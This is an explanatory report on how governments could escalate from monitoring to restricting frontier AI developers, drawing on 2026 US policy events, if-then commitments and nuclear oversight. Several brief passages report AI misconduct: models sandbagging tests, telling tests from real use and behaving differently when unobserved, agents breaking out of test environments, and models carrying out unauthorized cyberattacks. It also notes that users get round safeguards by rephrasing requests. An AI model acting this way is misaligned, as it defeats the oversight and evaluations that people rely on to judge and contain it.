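# Escalation frameworks for AI risk: triggers that move governments from monitoring to restriction

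## What an escalation framework specifies

An escalation framework for AI is a plan, written in advance, for how a government moves from monitoring the companies that build the most capable AI models to restricting them. It specifies which observations trigger which measures, which official orders each measure and what condition ends it. Regulators of nuclear plants and dangerous pathogens have used comparable plans for decades. Most of the pieces of a framework for AI already exist in company policies, draft laws and officials' improvised decisions, but few governments have combined them.

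### Models, tests, safeguards and catastrophic risk

The models at issue are general-purpose, meaning they learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from drafting text to writing code to answering questions in biology. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also included danger in their definition, which covers highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because a regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what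 those models can do. They conceded that their definition was not precise enough for regulation.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The relevant evaluations cover biology, cyberattack, autonomy (working for long stretches without a person) and AI research itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 2026) reports a typical result. When tested on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the new model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the test conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, reports that companies and governments rely partly on such results when they decide about releases. It also warns that test performance does not reliably predict behaviour in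 use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Safeguards lower the risk without changing what the model could do. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter the output, check who the users are and guard the weights against theft. OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6, for instance, can halt a suspicious answer midway while a larger model reviews the conversation. The danger from a released model therefore depends on how hard its safeguards are to get round as well as on its test scores. Bengio and colleagues note that users still sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

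There is no agreed point at which ordinary harm becomes catastrophic. Anderljung and colleagues had in mind significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society, on a global scale. American legislative drafts set a much lower and more exact threshold. In one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated in 2026, the threshold is more than 50 people killed or severely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The News International, in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, compares this formula to an existing Californian law. The draft covers harm caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside its developer's authority and nobody can reliably direct or stop it. Slower harms, such as lost jobs, fit an escalation framework badly because no single test or event shows when they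 have begun.

### Where monitoring ends

Under monitoring, a government collects information through reports, tests, audits and incident notices, but the developer may lawfully proceed whatever the government learns. Restriction is a binding limit on training, internal use, release or access.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI was monitoring by that standard. Companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to notify the government and disclose their safety test results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order did not require them to run any particular test. The order of June 12, 2026 that took two Claude models offline was plainly a restriction, because Anthropic had to comply even though it disputed the order.

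A mandatory test before release can be either monitoring or part of a restriction. If the law requires a company to test its model and submit the results, but lets it release the model immediately whatever they show, the test is monitoring, even if it costs millions. The test becomes part of a restriction once the release has to wait for an official's approval, or an official can block it based on the results. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked agencies to design a scheme in which companies could give the government early access to a new model for up to 30 days before its wider release. This is monitoring as long as companies may decline. If the 30 days were compulsory, they would be a mild restriction, even if no official ever examined the model.

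A delay that officials request and a company accepts is a harder case. In June 2026 two White House offices, for cyber policy and for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but wrote that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its position voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

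The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, rejects that description in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat behind the request, and that a scheme is voluntary only in name if the government punishes companies that don't cooperate. The argument is plausible, though it rests on a guess about what OpenAI would have done without the precedent. The GPT-5.6 delay was not a restriction under the definitions used here, because no order bound the company, but it had the same effect on users waiting for the model. A request also gives a court little to review and needs no published threshold or end date, so a framework that covers only formal orders will miss much of what governments do.

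### The five parts

A complete framework specifies an indicator, a trigger, a response level, a decision-maker and an exit rule. The row below, including its numbers, is an invented example; a real framework would have many such rows.

| Part | Entry in the invented row |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many of 40 simulated company networks a model takes over without human help, with its safeguards off, in tests by a government institute |
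| Trigger | 20 networks or more puts the model on level 3 |
| Response level | Level 3 of 5: release to vetted security teams only. (Levels 1 and 2 are monitoring, level 4 bars all release, level 5 also stops further training.) |
| Decision-maker | The institute's director certifies the score; the regulator signs the order within five working days; the developer can appeal to a court |
| Exit rule | The order ends when a repeat test, with safeguards on, shows that hired attackers can get the model through no more than 2 networks. It lapses after 90 days unless the regulator renews it and publishes the reasons |

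Suppose a developer's new model takes over 23 networks. The director certifies the score, and the regulator signs the order three days later. Security teams at banks and hospitals get the model, but the public does not. The developer spends six weeks improving the safeguards, after which the hired attackers take over only one network, and the order ends about a month early.

A score of 14 would not have triggered anything in this row. A careful drafter would add another row that starts at, say, 12 networks and requires only more frequent testing. The gap between 12 and the point of real danger is a safety buffer, which leaves extra time in case the test understates what the model can do. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends that the capability staff must report be well below the one that halts work. She was writing about a project that the government would run. Her reasoning also applies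 to private companies, but a company has more to gain from disputing the score.

Indicators can be quantities, such as a test score or the computing power used in training, or events, such as a theft of model weights or a reported incident. Computing power is attractive as an indicator because officials can measure it before a model exists. But it tracks danger only loosely because, as Anderljung and colleagues observed, developers can also reach the frontier through better data and new algorithms.

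A threshold is the value at which something is supposed to change, and it becomes a trigger when a response depends on it, though people often use the terms interchangeably. On paper, the United States has a threshold but no trigger. The June 2026 executive order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The same section disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this provides the framework for a binding regime but leaves out the binding part.

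Response levels matter because officials with only one strong measure have to choose between using it and doing nothing. Anderljung and colleagues expected that in many cases the right response would lie between the two, with a model released under added safeguards. In the row above, one person certifies the fact and another signs the order. In American practice, it is often unclear who does either. The Cato Institute, in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, complains that nobody knows which agency judges whether companies keep their commitments, or what counts as breaking them. Cato is libertarian and fears an overbearing state, while the Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Although they disagree about how much power the government should have, both ask for much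 the same document.

The end of the GPT-5.6 delay shows why a framework needs a rule for lifting restrictions. Axios's *Scoop* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that OpenAI received approval in July after more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and after meetings for which the company kept technical experts in Washington. Although that may well have been a sensible way to end the delay, the government had not finalized its standards for such releases, so OpenAI probably could not have known beforehand what result would be good enough.

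### Red lines, licences, response plans and pauses

An escalation framework most closely resembles the if-then commitments that AI companies write for themselves. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises stronger security and real-time monitoring if a model turns out to help novices make weapons of mass destruction. A government framework has the same conditional form, but a public authority can enforce the response.

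A red line is a prohibition with no steps before it, so the law places no restrictions on a developer until they cross it, then applies the full penalty. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one, with 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence, or AI beyond the human level. Bengio and colleagues note that it is also difficult to decide where to draw red lines and how to enforce them. An escalation framework can still include a red line as its top level, with the lower levels serving as warnings.

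Under a licence, the developer may not begin, or may not release, until an authority agrees, and the developer has to make the case. Under an escalation framework, the developer carries on until an indicator crosses a threshold, and the government has to show that this has happened. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills, one of which, the MONITOR Act, would create a licence in this sense because it would require approval before an advanced model's release. In practice the two can look alike, especially where every frontier model has to pass through government testing. The test that usually distinguishes them is whether the company may release its model if the regulator's deadline passes without a decision, since a licence would not allow that.

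An escalation framework can come into force when nobody has been harmed, whereas an incident response plan deals with harm already under way. The plan covers who cuts the connection, who warns the hospitals and who has the authority to shut the model off. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called for "well-defined government response capabilities" after AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that leading developers are rehearsing for a runaway AI. Escalation and incident response overlap when an incident at one company leads the government to restrict similar models at others, which goes beyond responding to the original incident.

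A general pause has no trigger because it starts on a set date, regardless of test results. William Lawrence, newly elected to Congress from Michigan, has called for a pause on AI development, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). People also use "pause" for a halt that begins only when a model crosses a defined threshold, but that kind has a trigger and belongs among the upper levels of an escalation framework.

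### Why the question is live in late 2026

Developers have published conditional rules since 2023, and 12 companies issued or revised theirs in 2025, but these rules remain largely voluntary and outsiders have seldom checked whether companies follow them. Governments have legislated mostly for transparency about testing, safety plans and incidents, as in the EU, South Korean and California laws that Bengio and colleagues survey. Graded powers to restrict a model are much rarer. In 2026 the United States relied on a request in one case and an export-control order in another, which Axios, in *AI+ Government*, called a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules. Its framework for frontier models was still unpublished in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The accord that the heads of the large AI companies signed with President Trump in September is also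 voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). By then frontier models had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, and industry leaders were urging Congress to step in. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 with several bills drafted, but the president dislikes anything that might slow the industry. They also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may not get it until the harm has happened.

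## The argument for setting triggers in advance

AI models gain new capabilities within months, while evidence about the harm they do takes much longer to collect. This creates the evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers risk acting too early or too late. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that after a sudden leap in capability it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. More research helps only up to a point because, as Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 edition, developers already hold some of the missing evidence and keep much of it private.

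The 2025 edition also mentioned a partial solution, which is to build early warning systems that trigger specific measures when new evidence of risk arrives. A government with such a system has to decide what it would do if certain evidence turned up, but it doesn't have to decide now whether a danger is near.

### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) was an early full statement of this idea, which he had helped develop in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In his version, the developer delays release or further development if the safeguards a capability requires aren't ready.

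Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is what he calls a tripwire capability, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, well enough to give that person a substantial chance (more than 10%, for instance) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) later proposed six capabilities that might deserve this kind of advance commitment.

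Much of the appeal of setting triggers in advance is political. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can support the same commitment, because the first expects safeguards soon and the second expects to pay for little more than tests. Karnofsky treated company policies as prototypes and thought governments might be able to base regulation on them in about two years. Those two years have passed, and most of the resulting law concerns transparency.

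Written out as premises, the argument for government triggers runs as follows:

1. Observable signs will come before severe harm.
2. People can specify those signs beforehand and measure them.
3. A restriction that begins after the signs and before the harm still works.
4. Governments act faster and more predictably on rules they agreed beforehand.
5. Restricting before any sign appears costs more than it saves.

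The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3. If nobody can measure the signs, or if a restriction comes too late to help once they appear, waiting for a trigger gains nothing, and governments must choose between restricting early and accepting the risk. Premise 5 therefore depends on both. Premise 1 only has to be true in a fairly weak form, and premise 4 matters mainly in the dispute with people who would rather decide case by case.

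### Premise 1: signs come before harm

Capabilities that appear in one jump, which researchers call emergent, would seem to refute this. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability as one that is absent from smaller models but present in larger ones. A stricter definition adds that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

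Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Many of them thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but they had greatly underestimated progress. On FrontierMath, a harder set of research-level problems, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release in November 2024.

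Some apparent jumps in AI ability come from how testers score it. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks, and at 95% per step it will complete about 36%. Testers who record only completed attacks will see a sudden jump, while those who score each step will see steady progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, holds that large discontinuous jumps are unusual as long as the inputs to AI development increase continuously, although the overall pace may accelerate.

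Methods for predicting the remaining jumps are still at an early stage. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports success in test settings but doesn't claim that its method works for frontier models. The method relies on a known precursor, an earlier change in the model that signals the ability is coming, and researchers know of no precursor for most of the capabilities that worry regulators. It also relies on comparison runs in which the ability never develops, but a frontier developer has only one run to study.

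Premise 1 doesn't need forecasts, however. If every new model is tested before its release, the results will show a jump from one model to the next before it causes harm. But the jump comes without notice, so the lower response levels are never used, and the developer may have no safeguards ready.

### Premise 2: people can specify and measure the signs

An experiment to settle Karnofsky's example would give people without expertise the model, basic equipment and some time, ask them to produce and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that doesn't have the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel to find out where advice helps most. Most often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

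These tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to guide a novice through the whole job, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. The tests were good enough while models failed them. By 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons, and they released them with additional safeguards. So people can often specify in advance only the point at which they can no longer rule out the danger. A framework can use that point as a trigger, but it's a weaker sign than the premise suggests.

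A model could also pass every safety test and then fail in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Neither case was close to a catastrophe, but a test for dangerous capabilities can miss problems in the same way. It can also miss them because the model underperforms during the test, which is called sandbagging and has been observed in experiments.

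Karnofsky adds that a model which seems to lack a capability may show it after different prompting, further training, or with better tools. He proposes that experienced researchers try hard to get the best performance out of the model, but concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. Premise 2 looks reasonably sound for knowledge and skills that testers can draw out with enough effort. It is much weaker for loss of control, because the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

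### Premise 3: a restriction still works after the signs

Even when a trigger fires on time, the restriction will achieve little if the developer has already published the model's weights or someone has stolen them. Anyone with a copy can undo the refusal training, and no order can recall the copies.

The argument assumes that testing and the official decision together take less time than the gap between the first detectable warning sign and the first opportunity for serious harm. If the harm depends on public release, a government can make that gap as long as it likes by requiring tests before release. But theft and loss of control can happen while the model is still inside the company, perhaps before anyone has tested the finished version. Secure storage therefore has to be ready before a model reaches the tripwire. For the same reason, the Carnegie Endowment paper sets out an expectation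 that developers will pause once warning signs suggest they are approaching the tripwire.

Legislators can also shorten the time for useful action through the wording of a law. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". If officials or judges take "imminent" literally, the secretary will be able to use this power only when little time remains for a suspension to help.

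Even a prompt restriction becomes less effective over time. Karnofsky expects any given capability to become cheaper and easier to produce, which brings in more developers and makes it less likely that all of them will follow the same practices. Restricting the first dangerous model allows time to patch software, for example, or to tighten controls on the sale of synthetic DNA, but it won't permanently keep others from developing the capability. Premise 3 is therefore easiest to defend if "works" means "delays the harm long enough to prepare for it".

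### Premise 4: agreed rules make governments faster and more predictable

Few governments have written triggers for AI, so most of the evidence on whether triggers hold comes from companies, and it isn't encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change in an online post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Another cited Karnofsky's 2024 paper to question his consistency, and he answered that his writing on if-then commitments had always presented them as a route to policy. The paper largely supports his answer. In it he warned that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low,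 and even suggested an escape clause for companies whose less careful rivals were close to overtaking them.

Unlike a company policy, a law also binds competitors, and no company can rewrite it alone. But governments can still rewrite it. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and rivalry between countries can put the same pressure on a legislature that rivalry between companies put on Anthropic.

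Advance rules can also distort the evidence they depend on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports the company's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Officials whose certification would halt a flagship product could feel similar pressure, which is a reason to have one body certify the test result and another order the restriction.

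Setting triggers in advance plausibly speeds up the response, because officials who have already settled the legal basis and the measure don't have to invent them during a crisis. Predictability depends more on how easily someone can change the rule once it becomes burdensome.

### Premise 5: restricting before any sign costs too much

People who want immediate restrictions on AI reject this premise. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes a bill that Senator Sanders and Texas congressman Casar announced in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has established rules and a review process for models.

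A serious economic argument for moving early is that when a risk can spread quickly and exponentially, the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of early intervention often just add up (*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, 2025). Suppose the damage from a hazard doubles every month and a restriction costs a fixed amount per month. After ten months, the restriction has cost ten times its monthly price, while the damage has grown about a thousandfold. This favours restriction only if the hazard is real and the restriction stops it, and if that is unlikely enough, the result reverses. The paper's own example of early intervention is also a response to a warning sign, in this case interim test results. So the argument supports setting triggers low more than it supports restricting without any trigger.

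Others reply that the signs are already here. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what commitments people would have written in 2020, and suggests a pause if AI behaved in ways that looked deceptive or misaligned. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and developers carried on. But one could also conclude that a 2020 trigger would have halted the whole field over behaviour seen partly in contrived experiments. Both sides accept waiting for signs but disagree about which signs count.

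In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that he would consider an immediate pause bad if it rested on executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn, was patchily enforced, and didn't slow progress in hardware and algorithms, though he wasn't confident in this. The concern makes sense because developers could come out of such a pause with better chips and methods and move faster than before.

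A ban also faces the problem of measurement. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Somebody would have to decide whether a given model meets that definition, and the question could arise immediately. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The pause would end in a regime where the agency monitors frontier models for dangerous capabilities and supervises their removal, which closely resembles an escalation framework.

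The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It gives examples of possible red lines but doesn't endorse any specific one. Some concern uses, such as delegating the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system. Governments could prohibit these uses now without testing any models, and they have little reason to wait for a warning sign. Other examples concern what a system can do, such as the uncontrolled release of AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. To enforce that prohibition, a regulator would need much the same tests as it would to apply a trigger.

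Premise 5 is therefore too broad. It is most convincing for general restrictions on development, which are expensive, and for dangers that tests can detect. Acting before any sign of danger may well do less damage than waiting when the prohibition is narrow and costs little, or when nobody could detect the harm in time or reverse it.

### Restriction on speculative evidence

The opposite criticism is that triggers will lead governments to restrict too much. Some opponents deny the danger. WLRN reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". People who take the danger seriously can still object that a cautious framework will restrict some harmless models by design, because its tests are easier than the dangerous task itself and a safety buffer lowers the threshold further. Those harmed by these restrictions, such as patients whose treatment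 arrives a year later, are hard to identify and won't appear in any incident report.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* grants that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but says that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm would be severe. It therefore prioritizes work that has empirical support or looks necessary, and defers risks for which better evidence will arrive while there is still time to design a response.

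Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are more suspicious of calls for evidence. They point out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s used the same language to delay regulation, and they want regulators to start by helping people find and study the risks. The comparison is limited because doctors in the 1960s could study people who were already ill, and nobody has observed an AI-assisted pandemic. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, therefore count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm.

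Response levels make this dispute easier to handle because governments can demand stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. A suggestive test result may be enough to justify requiring more tests, while an order to stop training should need much stronger evidence.

### Thresholds read as permission

A threshold also affects the models below it. The version of OpenAI's safety policy that Karnofsky described in 2024 allowed deployment only of models with a risk score of "medium" or lower after safeguards, which could easily be read as saying that a "medium" model is fine to deploy. Karnofsky's own commitment leaves models without the tripwire capability alone. He counted this as an advantage, and it is one where safeguards are expensive. But a developer can aim for a model just short of the line, and once a test has come out low, it has little reason to look harder for what the test missed.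 In the invented row from the previous section, where taking over 20 simulated networks triggers a restriction, a model that takes over 19 is about as dangerous as one that takes over 20. If several developers release such models, they could create more risk than a single model that crosses the line.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 notes that some frameworks trigger measures when there is new evidence of risk, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. When the evidence is unclear, a release goes ahead if the government has to show danger, but is held back if the developer has to show safety, as under a licence.

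Drafters can discourage the permissive reading without going that far. A law can state that a score below the threshold is no defence if the model causes harm, and that the regulator may still act on other evidence. It can also allow the threshold to be revised. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. These provisions reduce the predictability described in premise 4, because a developer whose model scores below the threshold can no longer be sure that the government will not intervene.

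## Nuclear alert levels, plant oversight and safeguards

Nuclear regulators have used graded triggers for decades, so their records show what happens when people have to act on them. US nuclear plants declare one of four emergency classes when something goes wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, uses a separate table, the action matrix, to decide how closely to inspect each plant and when to shut it down. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and can start a process that ends at the UN Security Council.

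### The four emergency classes

NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines each class by the state of the plant and by what the declaration starts.

| Class | State of the plant | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have degraded; no release that needs action off the site | Operations staff stand ready |
| Alert | Safety has degraded substantially, or could; any release is far below federal limits | Emergency staff stand ready; outside authorities receive the plant's status |
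| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed, or probably will | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and the people needed for an evacuation report for duty |
| General emergency | The core has suffered substantial damage, or soon will, or staff have lost physical control of the site | Protective actions for the public, which planners chose in advance |

Operators can't debate what "substantial" means during an emergency, so each site translates the classes into emergency action levels. NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes these as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers", and many are instrument readings.

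At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, one such instrument measures radiation in the drywell, the structure immediately around the reactor. Under the plant's *Emergency Plan Implementing Procedure 5.7.1, Revision 66*, a reading above 240 rem per hour is enough by itself to show that the reactor coolant system has failed. A person who spent an hour at that level would become seriously ill. The plant once added the abbreviation for "loss-of-coolant accident" next to the figure to make clear that operators needed no other evidence, but later removed it as redundant.

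The emergency class depends on how many barriers remain between the fuel and the public. Plants base their action levels on guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, which counts three barriers: the metal cladding around the fuel, the coolant system and the containment building. If only the coolant system is lost, the plant declares an alert. If the drywell reading climbs to a second, higher figure, there is more radioactivity than the coolant could have carried, so the cladding must have failed too, and the plant declares a site area emergency. A third figure indicates so much fuel damage that the containment is also under threat, and the plant declares a general emergency. The drywell monitor isn't used to declare the lowest class, an unusual event, but a smaller leak, which operators measure in gallons per minute, would probably have led to one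 earlier.

Operators have 15 minutes to declare the emergency class once the readings are available, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The plant's emergency director makes the declaration and doesn't need the NRC's agreement. The declaration automatically brings people to their posts, but even in a general emergency, the highest class, the company only recommends evacuation or shelter, and state or local officials decide. None of the classes restricts the operator, so the scheme is closer to an incident response plan than to an escalation framework.

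Nuclear plants regularly declare the lower emergency classes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* reports 29 unusual events and three alerts across the United States in 2013, and nothing more serious. These declarations give staff practice and show where the guidance is unclear. For example, NEI (2024) revised its guidance to remove a section on short-lived events after feedback that the section could confuse people, and used operating experience to improve its advice on retracting a declaration.

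These classes are separate from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), though people often confuse the two. INES rates events from 1 to 7 to inform the public how serious they were, and a rating doesn't require anyone to act. Japan raised its rating of the Fukushima accident to level 7 on April 12, 2011, a month after the accident began and long after the government had ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave. An AI incident scale could also help compare events and inform the public, but it wouldn't be a trigger unless a law attached a response to it.

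### The action matrix

The NRC's routine oversight is much closer to what an AI framework would need, because it moves a company from monitoring to restriction. It began in 2000. *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, contains the current rules.

The inputs are inspectors' findings and performance indicators that the plants report every quarter. The indicators number nearly two dozen, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024), published by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. Each input gets a colour for its importance to safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. For many equipment faults, the colour has traditionally depended on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million is green, more than one in ten thousand is red, and white and yellow each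 cover a factor of ten in between.

The colours then place the plant in one of five columns.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All inputs green, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Other white inputs | An extra inspection of causes and repairs |
| 3 | One yellow input | A broader inspection, which also looks at safety culture |
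| 4 | Several yellow inputs or one red | The broadest inspection and a letter recording the operator's commitments; the NRC considers further orders, up to shutdown |
| 5 | Overall unacceptable performance | An order to shut down |

More senior officials become involved as the column number rises. A branch chief can handle Column 2. In Column 4, the agency's top staff official meets the company, which is also expected to appear before the commissioners, normally within six months.

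Much of the chapter is meant to stop plants from escaping a column on a technicality. In one example, a plant has a yellow finding that closes in the middle of the first quarter. In March inspectors identify another problem, which the NRC confirms as yellow only in the second quarter. The new finding counts from January 1, when the first was still open, so the plant goes to Column 4 for having two at once, even though the first closed before inspectors identified the second. A company can appeal against a colour, but the finding counts until the appeal succeeds. A plant whose indicator returns to green also stays in the higher column until the extra inspection is satisfactorily complete.

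The requirements for leaving Column 4 are stricter still. The commitment letter lists the actions the plant must take to leave, which must be "as clear and objective as possible", and the plant stays in the column until the NRC has checked them. Officials may continue some of the closer oversight for up to two years afterwards. The top staff official must approve any deviation from the matrix and inform the commissioners.

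The NRC places a plant in Column 5 when it lacks "reasonable assurance" that the operator can or will protect public health and safety. No set number of red findings triggers the move. The chapter's examples include repeated serious violations and managers who fail to fix known problems. A plant would normally pass through Column 4 first, but it doesn't have to. The NRC therefore applies the matrix almost mechanically when the consequence is another inspection, but relies on judgement when the consequence is closing a power station.

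Whether this works is disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) concluded after the first decade that the process left reactors "loitering" in the poorer columns instead of correcting them quickly. But the group also cited the Palo Verde plant in Arizona as an example of the process at its best, even though all three reactors there had spent more than four years outside the first column.

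The thresholds have also changed. An older NRC draft of the chapter treated two white inputs in one area of safety as equivalent to a yellow. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision in January 2026 that white inputs would no longer add up to Column 3. One commissioner, Marzano, marked his vote both "approved" and "disapproved" (*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*). A piece in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) argued against discounting white findings because they can warn of bigger problems, and gave the example of the Pilgrim plant, which ended up in Column 4.

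The same decision stopped counting white findings that operators identify themselves, although inspectors still follow them up. The change is meant to encourage operators to look for their own faults, and it addresses the same disincentive to report danger that Anthropic saw in its old safety policy. However, the regulator now counts fewer warning signs.

Then in March the commissioners voted to scale back the inspection programme. Together with earlier and proposed changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), which cites 25 years of safe operation and improved performance. Every plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at the site. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds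 that NRC staff can make future changes to the process without a vote unless a majority of commissioners asks for one. A long safety record is a reasonable ground for relaxing oversight, but under this arrangement officials can loosen a trigger with less public notice than before.

### Davis-Besse

In late 2001 NRC staff suspected that metal tubes passing through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, had cracked. Similar plants had already found such cracks. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the staff prepared an order to shut the reactor by December 31 for an inspection. FirstEnergy, the operator, said it could run safely until its planned refuelling at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order, and the plant ran until February 16, 2002.

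During the shutdown the company found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple into the steel lid, much worse damage than cracks. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's pressure. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, called the damage the most serious safety issue for the US nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Within a week of the discovery, the NRC sent a letter requiring its approval before the plant restarted (NRC 2002), and approval took two years.

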